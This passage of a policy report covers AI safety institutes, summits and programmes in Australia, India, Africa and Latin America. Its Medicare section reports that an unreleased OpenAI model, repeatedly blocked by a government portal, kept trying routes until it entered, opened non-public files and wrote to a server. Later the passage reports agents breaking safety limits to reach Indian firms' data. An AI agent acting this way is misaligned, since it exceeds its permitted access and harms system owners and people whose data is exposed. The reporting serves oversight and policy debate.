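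### The campaign for an institute

Australian advocates began asking for a national AI safety institute in 2023. In May 2024 Australia, like Germany, endorsed the Seoul statement on such institutes. That August, Sadler and Pour gave evidence to a Senate inquiry and repeated the request in a press release on Medianet. In March 2025 hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens called for an institute and for binding rules on high-risk uses of AI.

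Australia's governing Labor Party promised an AI safety institute before the 2025 election, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025). Ministers announced it on 25 November.

Sadler said in EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) that "this wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the campaign's supporters. The evidence for that claim is weak. The Seoul commitment came after the first calls but before the Senate evidence and the March appeal. The Business Council of Australia, a digital rights group and youth organisations also wanted an institute. The industry department's briefing to ministers, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, says the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to collaboration. Officials redacted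 parts of the briefing before releasing it under freedom-of-information law, so the full version may contain other reasons.

A week after announcing the institute, the government released its National AI Plan and suspended work on ten mandatory guardrails, the campaign's other request. Big business had supported the institute but opposed the guardrails. The suspension gave business what it wanted, according to *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025).

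The campaign may still have affected the timing of the announcement, or helped to get the promise into Labor's election programme. Eighteen months passed between Seoul and the announcement, and a government can easily forget a summit promise if nobody at home mentions it. Noetel's survey adds little evidence for this, because the roughly 90% of respondents who said they would trust AI more if Australia had an institute studying its risks gave up nothing by agreeing.

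### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government committed A$29.9 million (about US$21 million at late 2026 exchange rates) to the institute, according to the Australian Labor Party's *National AI Plan*. If the institute spent it all in one year, its budget would be a quarter of the British institute's annual budget. If it spread the money over four years, its budget would be about 6% of the British institute's each year.

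Officials were still working out the details when ministers announced the institute. In its briefing, the department asked ministers to note its approach by 8 December, two weeks after the announcement. In May 2026 ABC News reported that Kate Conroy had started as the first general manager, but the department said her team was still "working to establish" the institute. By 15 July the government was referring to its "recent establishment", so it probably opened between May and mid-July. It is part of the industry department, and its website mentions in-house technical specialists but not how many.

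Conroy has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University and is an air force reservist. She was chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems and advised the Queensland government on AI assurance, according to ASPI, an Australian defence think tank. Noetel had wanted someone who focused on frontier AI and had "credibility in Silicon Valley". Conroy's experience is mostly in defence and public administration, which should help her deal with regulators but may be less useful in negotiations with OpenAI.

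The institute's remit is also broader than campaigners wanted. Saeri had argued that it must focus on risks of severe or catastrophic harm. The institute's three official goals are to test new models and applications, help regulators respond to harms, and shape AI development in Australia's interests. At a forum in July, Conroy promised to tackle immediate harms too, particularly to the most marginalised Australians, according to ADM+S, a university research centre on automated decision-making. The institute is also working with CSIRO on alignment.

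The tests on the institute's website are joint exercises by the international network. They covered methods for testing models, how AI performs in different languages, and the risk that agents leak data or commit fraud. The network began this work in 2024, before the institute existed, and the website credits the contributions to Australia and its researchers. The institute had not yet published a test of its own on the site.

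Australia's AI Safety Institute has agreements with frontier AI companies and with its British counterpart, but it has no power to make a company cooperate. The British agreement provides for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, a journalist's newsletter, noted that the government had dropped its plans for an AI Act and an independent regulator, leaving a body with a modest budget to deal with an enormous problem.

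### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research team had an unreleased model look up public spending on medicines. The model reached a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it several times, but it kept trying other routes until it got in. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Officials found no sign that it had seen anyone's personal information or gone further into the network.

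| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal |
| August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier training incidents |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the government's cyber security centre |
| About 18 September | The responsible minister learns of it |
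| 19–20 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learns of it |
| 24 September | Albanese speaks to Sam Altman and tells the public |

Most of the delay was OpenAI's. Eighty-four days passed before the company told anyone in Australia, and it had known for at least ten of those days. The government then took five days to pass the email to its cyber specialists, perhaps because the message arrived in a public mailbox and didn't look like a report of a break-in by a foreign company's AI.

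Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to anyone, and that its staff had treated the matter as a technical one for their technical counterparts. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had found that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

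He agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI discovered the break-in only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to search old records. That search was costing more than $500,000 a day and had already led the company to notify over 100 organisations worldwide.

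Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training and had notified the state of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents.

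### What the breach changed

Australia had begun moving towards binding rules before it learned of the breach. On 15 July Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and a new Office of AI to write them. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called this a reversal of the earlier voluntary approach. Parliament set up the joint committee in August. A survey that month found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

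The July plan emphasised energy and water for data centres and copyright protection for artists. After the breach, the government made frontier AI companies a separate target. On 10 November it accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, though it did not publish the full review. The same day it proposed a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

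- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- let independent evaluators test their models;
- report incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- follow the rules as the government updates them.

The first duty starts with development, so it could cover an unreleased model such as the one that entered the Medicare portal. Lawyers disagree about whether Europe's AI Act covers unreleased models.

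A duty to report would have helped less than it seems. If it had existed in June, OpenAI still could not have reported a breach it had not found. Even if it found the breach on August 1, immediate notice would have saved only 40 of the 84 days. Shortening the other 44 days depends on companies watching their own agents, or on outsiders who can check them.

In a letter on 12 October, the joint committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). In its final report, which has 46 recommendations, the committee said these experts should have "employee-like access". Companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of institutes,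 according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

Companies may hide faults from a body that can punish them, a problem that also worried the designers of Germany's institute. To address this, the report also recommends barring regulators from using compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. The November announcement left this protection out, and the rapid review recommended only that the government explore it.

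The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Whether the offence would cover a case like this one depends on what counts as harm, and Albanese described the direct consequences as minor. In November it was still unclear whether the break-in had violated existing Australian law. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027 but has not yet defined which companies the rules will cover.

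The Australian AI Safety Institute gained most from the breach. Albanese included it in the taskforce that reviewed the incident, and the government wants it to carry out the independent assessments that the new regulator would enforce. The joint committee asked for the institute to receive more funding. The professional body for Australian technology workers asked where the testers would come from, which could strengthen the case for supporting local training programmes.

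The effect on the independent safety groups is harder to show. The breach gave them an Australian example of a danger that many people had considered remote, and the government now proposes binding rules for AI companies, which the groups had wanted for years. But the taskforce included only public bodies, and the clearest signs of official respect for the groups came earlier. The Gradient Institute helped write the national guidance in 2025. In July 2026, two months before the breach became public, the University of Sydney hosted the Australian AI Safety Forum, which the government's institute sponsors. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, by a software engineer who took part, describes two days of discussion among researchers, officials, companies and civil society groups.

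## India: the road to the 2026 AI Impact Summit and what followed

India's high paper count and its absence from the staff count suggest that it has many more people who could work on AI safety than jobs for them. Most domestic funding for this work comes from the government, which hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made economic development its subject rather than safety.

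### Many engineers, few safety jobs

The government trains AI engineers through the IndiaAI Mission, launched in March 2024. According to an answer to the Parliament of India, there are yearly fellowships for 400 undergraduates and 500 master's students. The government's Press Information Bureau says that IndiaAI and a related skills programme are supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. That is about twelve times the number of people who worked on AI safety worldwide in 2025. These students are possible recruits to the field, but few of them will specialise in safety.

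Applications for research money give a better idea of how many people want to do the work. The Mission has a budget of over ₹103 billion (about $1.1 billion), and its Safe and Trusted AI programme funds safety projects. The government chose its first eight projects from more than 2,000 proposals, according to Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission*, a short news item. A second call, which opened in December 2024, drew over 400 proposals for five awards, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. Across both calls, about one proposal in 185 succeeded. Some teams may have applied twice, and many proposals may have been weak, but demand for this funding clearly far exceeds supply.

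The first eight projects include work on synthetic data, bias reduction and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something it learned). The later five range from deepfake detection to security tests of generative AI. Unlearning could one day remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but most of these subjects are closer to what Indian officials call responsible AI than to loss of control, which many researchers in Berkeley work on.

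The same is true of the best-known research centres. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) is part of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and its head, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted the government's AI governance guidelines. In a paper on voluntary commitments, CeRAI suggests that the government could require companies to adopt such commitments to qualify for public contracts or IndiaAI funding. Companies could still legally refuse, but they would lose access to those contracts and funds.

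The Centre for Communication Governance, at the National Law University in Delhi, approaches AI through law and civil liberties, and Digital Futures Lab in Goa studies its effects on society in the Global South. There is also some commercial work, for instance at the testing company AiEnsured. Students in India who worry mainly about catastrophic risks from AI have few organizations to join.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

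On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced a national AI safety institute. The Press Information Bureau (2025) said the institute would take a "techno-legal approach", meaning it would rely on technical tools as well as legal rules. The bureau named the eight research projects, which the ministry had already commissioned, as part of the effort.

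The IndiaAI Safety Institute has a hub-and-spoke design. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) explains that universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. In May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the hub assigns the partner work that suits its expertise. The institute's four tasks are to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidelines, train people and prepare the country for the next generation of AI systems.

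France's INESIA, whose member organisations employ its staff, works in a similar way. In India the design could spread money well beyond Delhi and create safety jobs in universities that already have capable engineers. It is less suitable for testing unreleased frontier models, because a company that shows a government such a model will want to deal with one team in one secure place rather than with cells at a dozen universities.

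By May 2026 the summit was over, and the ministry was still advertising for a director more than fifteen months after Vaishnaw's announcement.

### From safety to impact

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was open to the public, unlike the 2023 Bletchley summit, a closed meeting about the risks of the most advanced models. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to about 600,000. The organisers arranged the summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or working groups.

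Indian officials and the scholars who supported them had several reasons for the change of subject, the first of which was access. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier summits neglected questions that matter more in poorer countries, such as who controls computing power and how AI can reach people far from big cities. In their view, the summit established that spreading the benefits of AI is a legitimate aim in itself and need not wait until safety questions are answered.

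Language was another reason. India has 22 officially recognised languages, while companies have done most AI work in English, which fewer than a fifth of the world's people speak. Casovan wrote in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that language came up in almost every session she attended. A model that gives a farmer bad advice in Marathi is a safety problem too, though not the kind the Bletchley summit focused on. Jobs also mattered in a country with so many young engineers, and one working group dealt only with skills and retraining.

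CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, describes the summit as a way for India to avoid having AI rules written by a few American companies or by European regulators focused on European markets. It places India between the United States and Europe but closer to the United States, because Indian policy emphasises opportunity and avoids binding rules.

That fits India's domestic policy. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and industry regulators. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that India would regulate "only when necessary", according to *Taking stock*, a review by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. But six days before the summit opened, the ministry issued binding rules that require online platforms to label AI-generated content, block sexual images of children and remove prohibited content within three hours.

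### The New Delhi declaration

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a section for each chakra, and nearly every section points to a voluntary document or platform.

| Chakra | Main voluntary outcome |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses of AI |
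| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles and a playbook on energy-efficient AI |

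The signatories mostly "take note of" these outcomes or "recognize" them, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a short text. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The working group on Safe and Trusted AI became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the final text.

The counts of endorsements differ mainly because countries kept joining. When the government published the declaration on 21 February, it had 88 endorsements, from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91. The ministry's list now has 92 entries, so one more country must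 have joined since then.

The 92 entries are 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues count the two organisations twice, giving 92 countries plus the organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which matches the total of 91 once the UN agency is included.

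The endorsers include China, Russia and every member of the G7. The United States and Britain signed, although they had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is not binding. India's diplomats deserve credit for the number of endorsers, but the text was also easy to sign because it required so little.

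### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 companies and other developers endorsed. *India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 of them: seven foreign (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket).

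They made two commitments, both voluntary:

- to study how people use their AI systems, and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments can understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity;
- to improve how they test their systems in under-represented languages and cultures, by working with governments and others on data, benchmarks and expertise.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as the questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies can choose their own tools and testing methods, which is sensible because a coding assistant and a health chatbot need different tests. But this freedom makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its commitments.

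The first commitment meant little new work for the largest companies, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind in 2025. The much smaller Indian developers may have more to do. Neither commitment requires a company to test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework or report an accident. The Seoul commitments of 2024 did cover frameworks.

### The investment pledges

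The largest numbers at the summit were for investment. Vaishnaw said he expected over $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). CPPR and The Asia Group put the total at $250 billion or more.

Two Indian conglomerates account for most of it. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If they spread the money evenly, they would spend about $50 billion in the first two years, so Vaishnaw's figure probably includes spending that is much further off. Among the foreign companies, Google repeated an earlier plan for a $15 billion centre in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft's $50 billion covers the whole Global South.

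Almost all of this will pay for data centres and the electricity to run them. It will create work for engineers, but there is no reason to expect much of the money to reach safety research.

### Objections and replies

Human rights groups objected that the summit did nothing about harms that were already happening. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, Amnesty International said the summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices". Amnesty was referring to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and software that decides who receives welfare. It had warned in 2024 that flawed data in such systems, in India and elsewhere, could cut people off from essential benefits. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit promised "little more than spectacle".

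Critics also complained about who was included. The summit gave heads of state and chief executives prominent meetings at which to set the agenda, but gave trade unions and rights groups nothing comparable. The summit's size did little to help groups that wanted to change the text.

Researchers and campaigners who worry about catastrophe found different things missing from the summit. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that none of this had reached the official outcome. AI Safety Connect, which held three events during the summit, welcomed the companies' commitments, but its co-founder Cyrus Hodes said they did "not yet address the hard questions", according to New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley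 computer scientist, was more positive. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

Defenders of the summit replied that it still covered safety under other names. Brookings describes safety as a practical matter of testing and standards, which people discussed throughout the week. Yoshua Bengio also presented the second International AI Safety Report at the summit. Casovan found more interest in cooperation and shared tools than she had expected, and thought the talks had almost returned to the spirit of Bletchley.

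The best evidence for this view is the Trusted AI Commons, which the working group had apparently first called the AI Safety Commons. It is meant to collect evaluation tools, benchmarks and methods for finding bias that any country can adapt. By the end of February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it, including Britain, Japan, Nigeria and Brazil but not the United States. India hosts its small secretariat. CPPR argues that access to shared benchmarks would help a government like Nigeria's check whether software it is buying treats people fairly.

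This only partly addresses the rights groups' concerns. An official who wants to audit a welfare system may find a useful tool in the Commons, but nobody can make a reluctant ministry use it. India's binding rules on AI content don't help either, since they apply to online platforms and not to the state's own use of AI. This does even less for people worried about loss of control. Few of the countries that need shared tools can inspect the internals of a frontier model, and the companies that could let them do so made no such commitment in New Delhi.

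Both groups of critics want enforceable rules, though they don't usually admit how much they agree. Amnesty wants to stop certain uses of AI, while Russell wants governments to guarantee that the systems themselves are safe. The Indian government had good reasons to put access and language on the agenda. It could also have included safety, as the Paris declaration did, although the United States might then have refused to sign again.

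### The months after the summit

The summit's critics soon had new evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, through a programme called Project Glasswing. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met Vaishnaw and told the banks to strengthen their defences. By July the Indian government was asking the United States to help it get access. Krishnan said that existing models were enough for 60–70% of the security testing India wanted to do, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

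The cybersecurity agency CERT-In later got access to Mythos, according to The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. CERT-In has run only small experiments because its officials do not want to put sensitive government data into a model on somebody else's servers. The British institute had been testing Mythos since April. The report does not mention India's own safety institute, and CERT-In was looking for flaws in Indian software rather than dangers in the model.

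CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents had broken their safety limits and reached sensitive data belonging to Indian firms. According to The Indian Express, the agents were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Both companies had endorsed the commitments in New Delhi, but the commitments did not require them to report such a break-in to the Indian authorities.

In late September the Indian government still saw no reason to slow its work on AI, arguing that India concentrates on applications and models for people's needs (Shinde, 2026, *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*). That is a fair reason not to slow Indian developers, but it hardly applies to foreign models, on which most Indian users depend. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents and delay releases. His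 company sells testing, so it would probably gain from such rules.

#### The institute

The safety institute had few visible results in 2026. In March the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described eight responsible AI projects and tools on ten themes, much as officials had before the summit. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article of 1 October, argued that the country still had no body dedicated solely to testing the models that reach Indian users, and called for the institute to start work at once. The writer wanted it to serve the armed forces as well as consumers, since officers who buy AI systems cannot check whether a model suits Indian conditions and should not have to rely on the seller's assurance.

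Shinde, by contrast, writes that the government has already established the institute. Both descriptions can be true, because the institute exists as a budget heading, a set of projects and a plan for partner cells, but has apparently not become a working laboratory. There is no sign that the institute or its funded projects have published an evaluation of a frontier model.

#### The commitments

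Companies have until the Geneva summit in June 2027 to publish their findings on how people use AI. On languages, Anthropic announced during the summit week that it would develop tests with three Indian organisations: Karya, which pays people to create language data; Digital Green, which advises farmers; and Adalat AI, whose software is used in courtrooms. This fits the second commitment well, although Anthropic must have planned it before signing.

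For the other companies, it will be hard to tell what they did because of the New Delhi summit and what they would have done anyway. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and a company that wants Indian customers needs a model that works in Indian languages. *Reflections and Recommendations*, by the Global Network Initiative, an international group that defends free expression and privacy online, asks the organisers of future summits to review earlier commitments as well as announce new ones.

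#### Local groups

There is little evidence that the summit brought Indian safety groups more staff or money. The government had invited proposals for its 13 research projects more than a year earlier, and the investment pledges did not go to these groups. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru, which may employ some engineers who would otherwise have gone abroad, but its main purpose is probably to serve customers.

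The groups did gain contacts. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans safety research and training suited to poorer countries. The Centre for Communication Governance took part in discussions of testing alongside The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Most of these foreign participants could simply fly in, whereas people from poorer countries often need help with visas and fares to attend a summit abroad. The Global Network Initiative wants organisers to provide that help, which will matter more in Geneva because Indian groups will have to travel there.

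## Africa and Latin America: programmes founded, grown and closed, 2022–2026

The oldest AI safety programmes in Africa and Latin America started in 2022. Most began as seminars or camps for students, and foreign philanthropies funded nearly all of them. Some have since become research programmes, and the University of Cape Town now runs a hub with money from the British and Canadian governments. Others have closed, including the two best known in Latin America.

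### ILINA in Nairobi

Cecil Abungu's ILINA Program looks for talented students and recent graduates across Africa. In 2024 it offered a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, and a fellowship aimed at recent graduates (ILINA Program, 2024). Fellows attended the seminar, then spent at least 20 hours a week from September to November on a research project, with a mentor and a $3,500 payment. Someone with a job or an unfinished degree could probably fit that in, unlike a full-time fellowship abroad.

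In 2024, ILINA Program fellows could work on animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI, but the programme has since focused more on AI. The governance topics in its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* include using existing legal standards to address catastrophic risks and making governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks. The 2026 call, *Junior Research Fellowship*, also offered a technical track.

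ILINA alumni have gone on to GovAI's research fellowship and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, though ILINA does not say how many. In February 2025 Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at ILINA, represented Africa at an online event on AI safety outside the richest countries. Brookings (2025) published the transcript.

### AI Safety South Africa and the Cape Town fellowship

Leo Hyams founded AI Safety South Africa (AISSA), which grew out of a Cape Town group. It has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Hyams says he has helped at least ten people decide to move their careers into AI safety, including a software engineer now at BlueDot Impact and a MATS fellow. He also led a team of four that completed four paid research tasks for the British AI Security Institute. Such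 work lets people in Cape Town earn money from safety research, although no large safety employer has an office there.

AISSA's biggest project so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together and what can go wrong when they do, such as several AI agents colluding. The Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, and the University of Cape Town was the academic partner. Principles of Intelligence, which has experience running fellowships, contributed its method.

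UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 fellowship places when the organisers had money for only six. They thought six was too few, because fellows learn from one another and one aim was to build a network around Cape Town. More than 1,000 people applied. Further funders came in, and ten fellows took part, about 1% of applicants. That is much more selective than MATS, but a free programme with ten places that accepts applications from the whole world will reject nearly everyone, however good the applicants are.

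The fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Six of those eight countries are outside Africa, so at most four of the ten places went to Africans. The organisers wanted to give African researchers a way into the field and to make Cape Town an international hub, partly for people who struggle to get visas elsewhere. With so few places, each one that goes to someone from outside Africa serves the second aim but leaves one fewer for African researchers.

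The eight mentors whom the Cooperative AI Foundation names worked at places such as Google DeepMind, MIT and Tübingen, where Sahar Abdelnabi has her group. None worked at an African institution. Research managers in Cape Town, including Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the university, gave day-to-day guidance.

More than 80 guests came to the closing event, where some fellows presented their work. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a discussion with other agents. Omer Abead designed a benchmark for whether an agent knows when it may pass on private information. Akash Kundu studied how agents might cooperate because they know they are similar.

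Hyams called the outcomes "phenomenal", but he was speaking as a director in his funder's announcement. The fellows produced posters and prototypes, which is normal after three months, and it is too early to know how many will find jobs in the field or publish their work. The programme brought local researchers together while it was running. On 27 March, AISSA held a workshop with Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab, where researchers presented work on safety, cooperative AI and governance.

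### The African Hub at the University of Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security has a more permanent base. The UCT AI Initiative leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the hub. At the launch, Emily Middleton, a senior British technology official, said she hoped it would become a "centre of gravity" for African-led research (AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*).

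It takes a broader view of safety than ILINA. It focuses particularly on disinformation and on harms to marginalised groups, such as fake images of women and girls. It also plans a technical safety course in the mathematics department and workshops on attacking models to find their faults.

The hub offers 15 places for honours students (honours in South Africa is a year of study after a bachelor's degree), four for master's students and one for a doctoral student. If it fills them, it will have twice as many people as the Cape Town fellowship, and they will leave with degrees. CeSIA's courses in Paris also let students learn about safety within the usual academic path, because they count towards a master's.

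Most of this is still a plan. The UCT AI Initiative lists the honours courses, the fellowships and a curriculum for policymakers as "planned". On another page it lists the hub's outcomes as at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two African countries. Those figures look like targets, since much of the training has yet to begin.

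The hub and the fellowship share people. Jonathan Shock, who directs the UCT AI Initiative, helps lead the hub and was one of the fellowship's university partners. This overlap makes it easier for fellows to find supervisors and for the hub to find students, but it also means much of Cape Town's safety work depends on a few people.

### Volunteer groups in Nigeria and East Africa

AI Safety Hub Nigeria, which started in 2025, wants to prepare Nigerians for fellowships such as MATS and for jobs in policy. Its main programme is a free four-week online course, followed by individual help with applications. It also wants to set up university groups, each with a student leader.

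The group advertises more than six university hubs on its website, but also describes four to six as its plan for the first year. It has a six-person leadership team and is seeking funding for that year. Its organisers hope to bring the ML4Good and ARENA camps to Nigeria so that students can attend without travelling abroad, and they are talking to groups in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa about a wider network.

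AI Safety East Africa, which asked donors for as little as $500, has also relied on unpaid work. Both groups can teach people cheaply and refer them to longer programmes, but neither can offer jobs. To take the next step, a graduate in Lagos or Nairobi will probably still have to compete with applicants from around the world.

### The 2025 proposals for a regional body

In April 2025 a summit in Kigali endorsed an Africa AI Council, the idea of Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. The council's purpose was mainly economic. A month later, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, proposed that it should deal with safety too. Their paper, which Brookings published, set out two steps:

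- The council would first convene a temporary working group of African experts, who would agree on a common African position, advise the council and represent it at international meetings.
- It would then create a permanent regional task force to study how AI risks appear in particular countries, check whether models on sale there meet safety standards, and help governments set up units of their own.

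The main argument for a regional task force is that it could start sooner than national institutes and do work that 40 governments would otherwise have to repeat. Plans for national AI governance in Africa often span 12 to 24 months or longer, and few countries have enough specialists to staff an institute. As national units grew, the task force would become a forum where they exchange results.

The weakest part of the plan is model testing. Even the British institute gets access to unreleased models only because companies agree to it, and an African task force would have less to offer them. It could still test released models in African languages and settings, which requires no permission. The council may also be a reluctant host, since Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expected it to avoid positions that rely heavily on regulation.

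They suggested building on existing organisations, including ILINA and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Abungu founded ILINA and would presumably benefit, but Africa has so few safety organisations that almost anyone qualified to write such a paper would have a similar interest.

Neither body existed by August 2025, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* by Segun, Adams and colleagues, including Wiaterek and Abungu (2025). Only 26.8% of the African states for which it had data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The paper called for more than the Brookings paper had: an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum at the African Union, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. It also called for public education about AI and policies that put the rights of the most vulnerable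 people first.

In September, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) repeated that the continent had no dedicated institute or policy centre. At a roundtable in February 2026, experts including Shock were still discussing how African organisations might work together (Digital Watch, *Toward Collective Action*, 2026). There is no public sign that the council has set up the working group or the task force.

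Others have begun some of the proposed work. The Cape Town hub plans research on African risks, model testing, and training for officials, much as the task force would have done. But it answers to a university and two foreign funders, so it cannot speak for African governments in negotiations, which was to be the working group's main job. Kenya can speak for itself in the international network of AI safety institutes, to which it belongs even though it had no institute of its own in 2025. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore overstated the exclusion when they wrote that Africa was shut out of the network's discussions.

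### Condor Camp and its offshoots

Condor Camp was the best-known AI safety programme in Brazil. It took talented students away for an intensive programme of lectures on alignment and governance, career panels and individual sessions with visiting specialists, according to FGV, a Brazilian university whose students attended. The organisers ran three camps in about two years.

Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa* reports a survey of alumni of the second and third camps, taken 12 and 6 months afterwards respectively, to which 70% replied. It found that 32% had shifted towards a career in AI safety, 25% were helping to build communities and 23% had done some research. Only 4% held a position in the field, such as a research assistantship at GovAI, but most were still students.

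The organisers also asked participants in the third camp how likely they would have been to achieve similar things without it, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and participants who enjoyed a free camp have some reason to rate it generously. More tangibly, two alumni wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at FGV in Rio de Janeiro.

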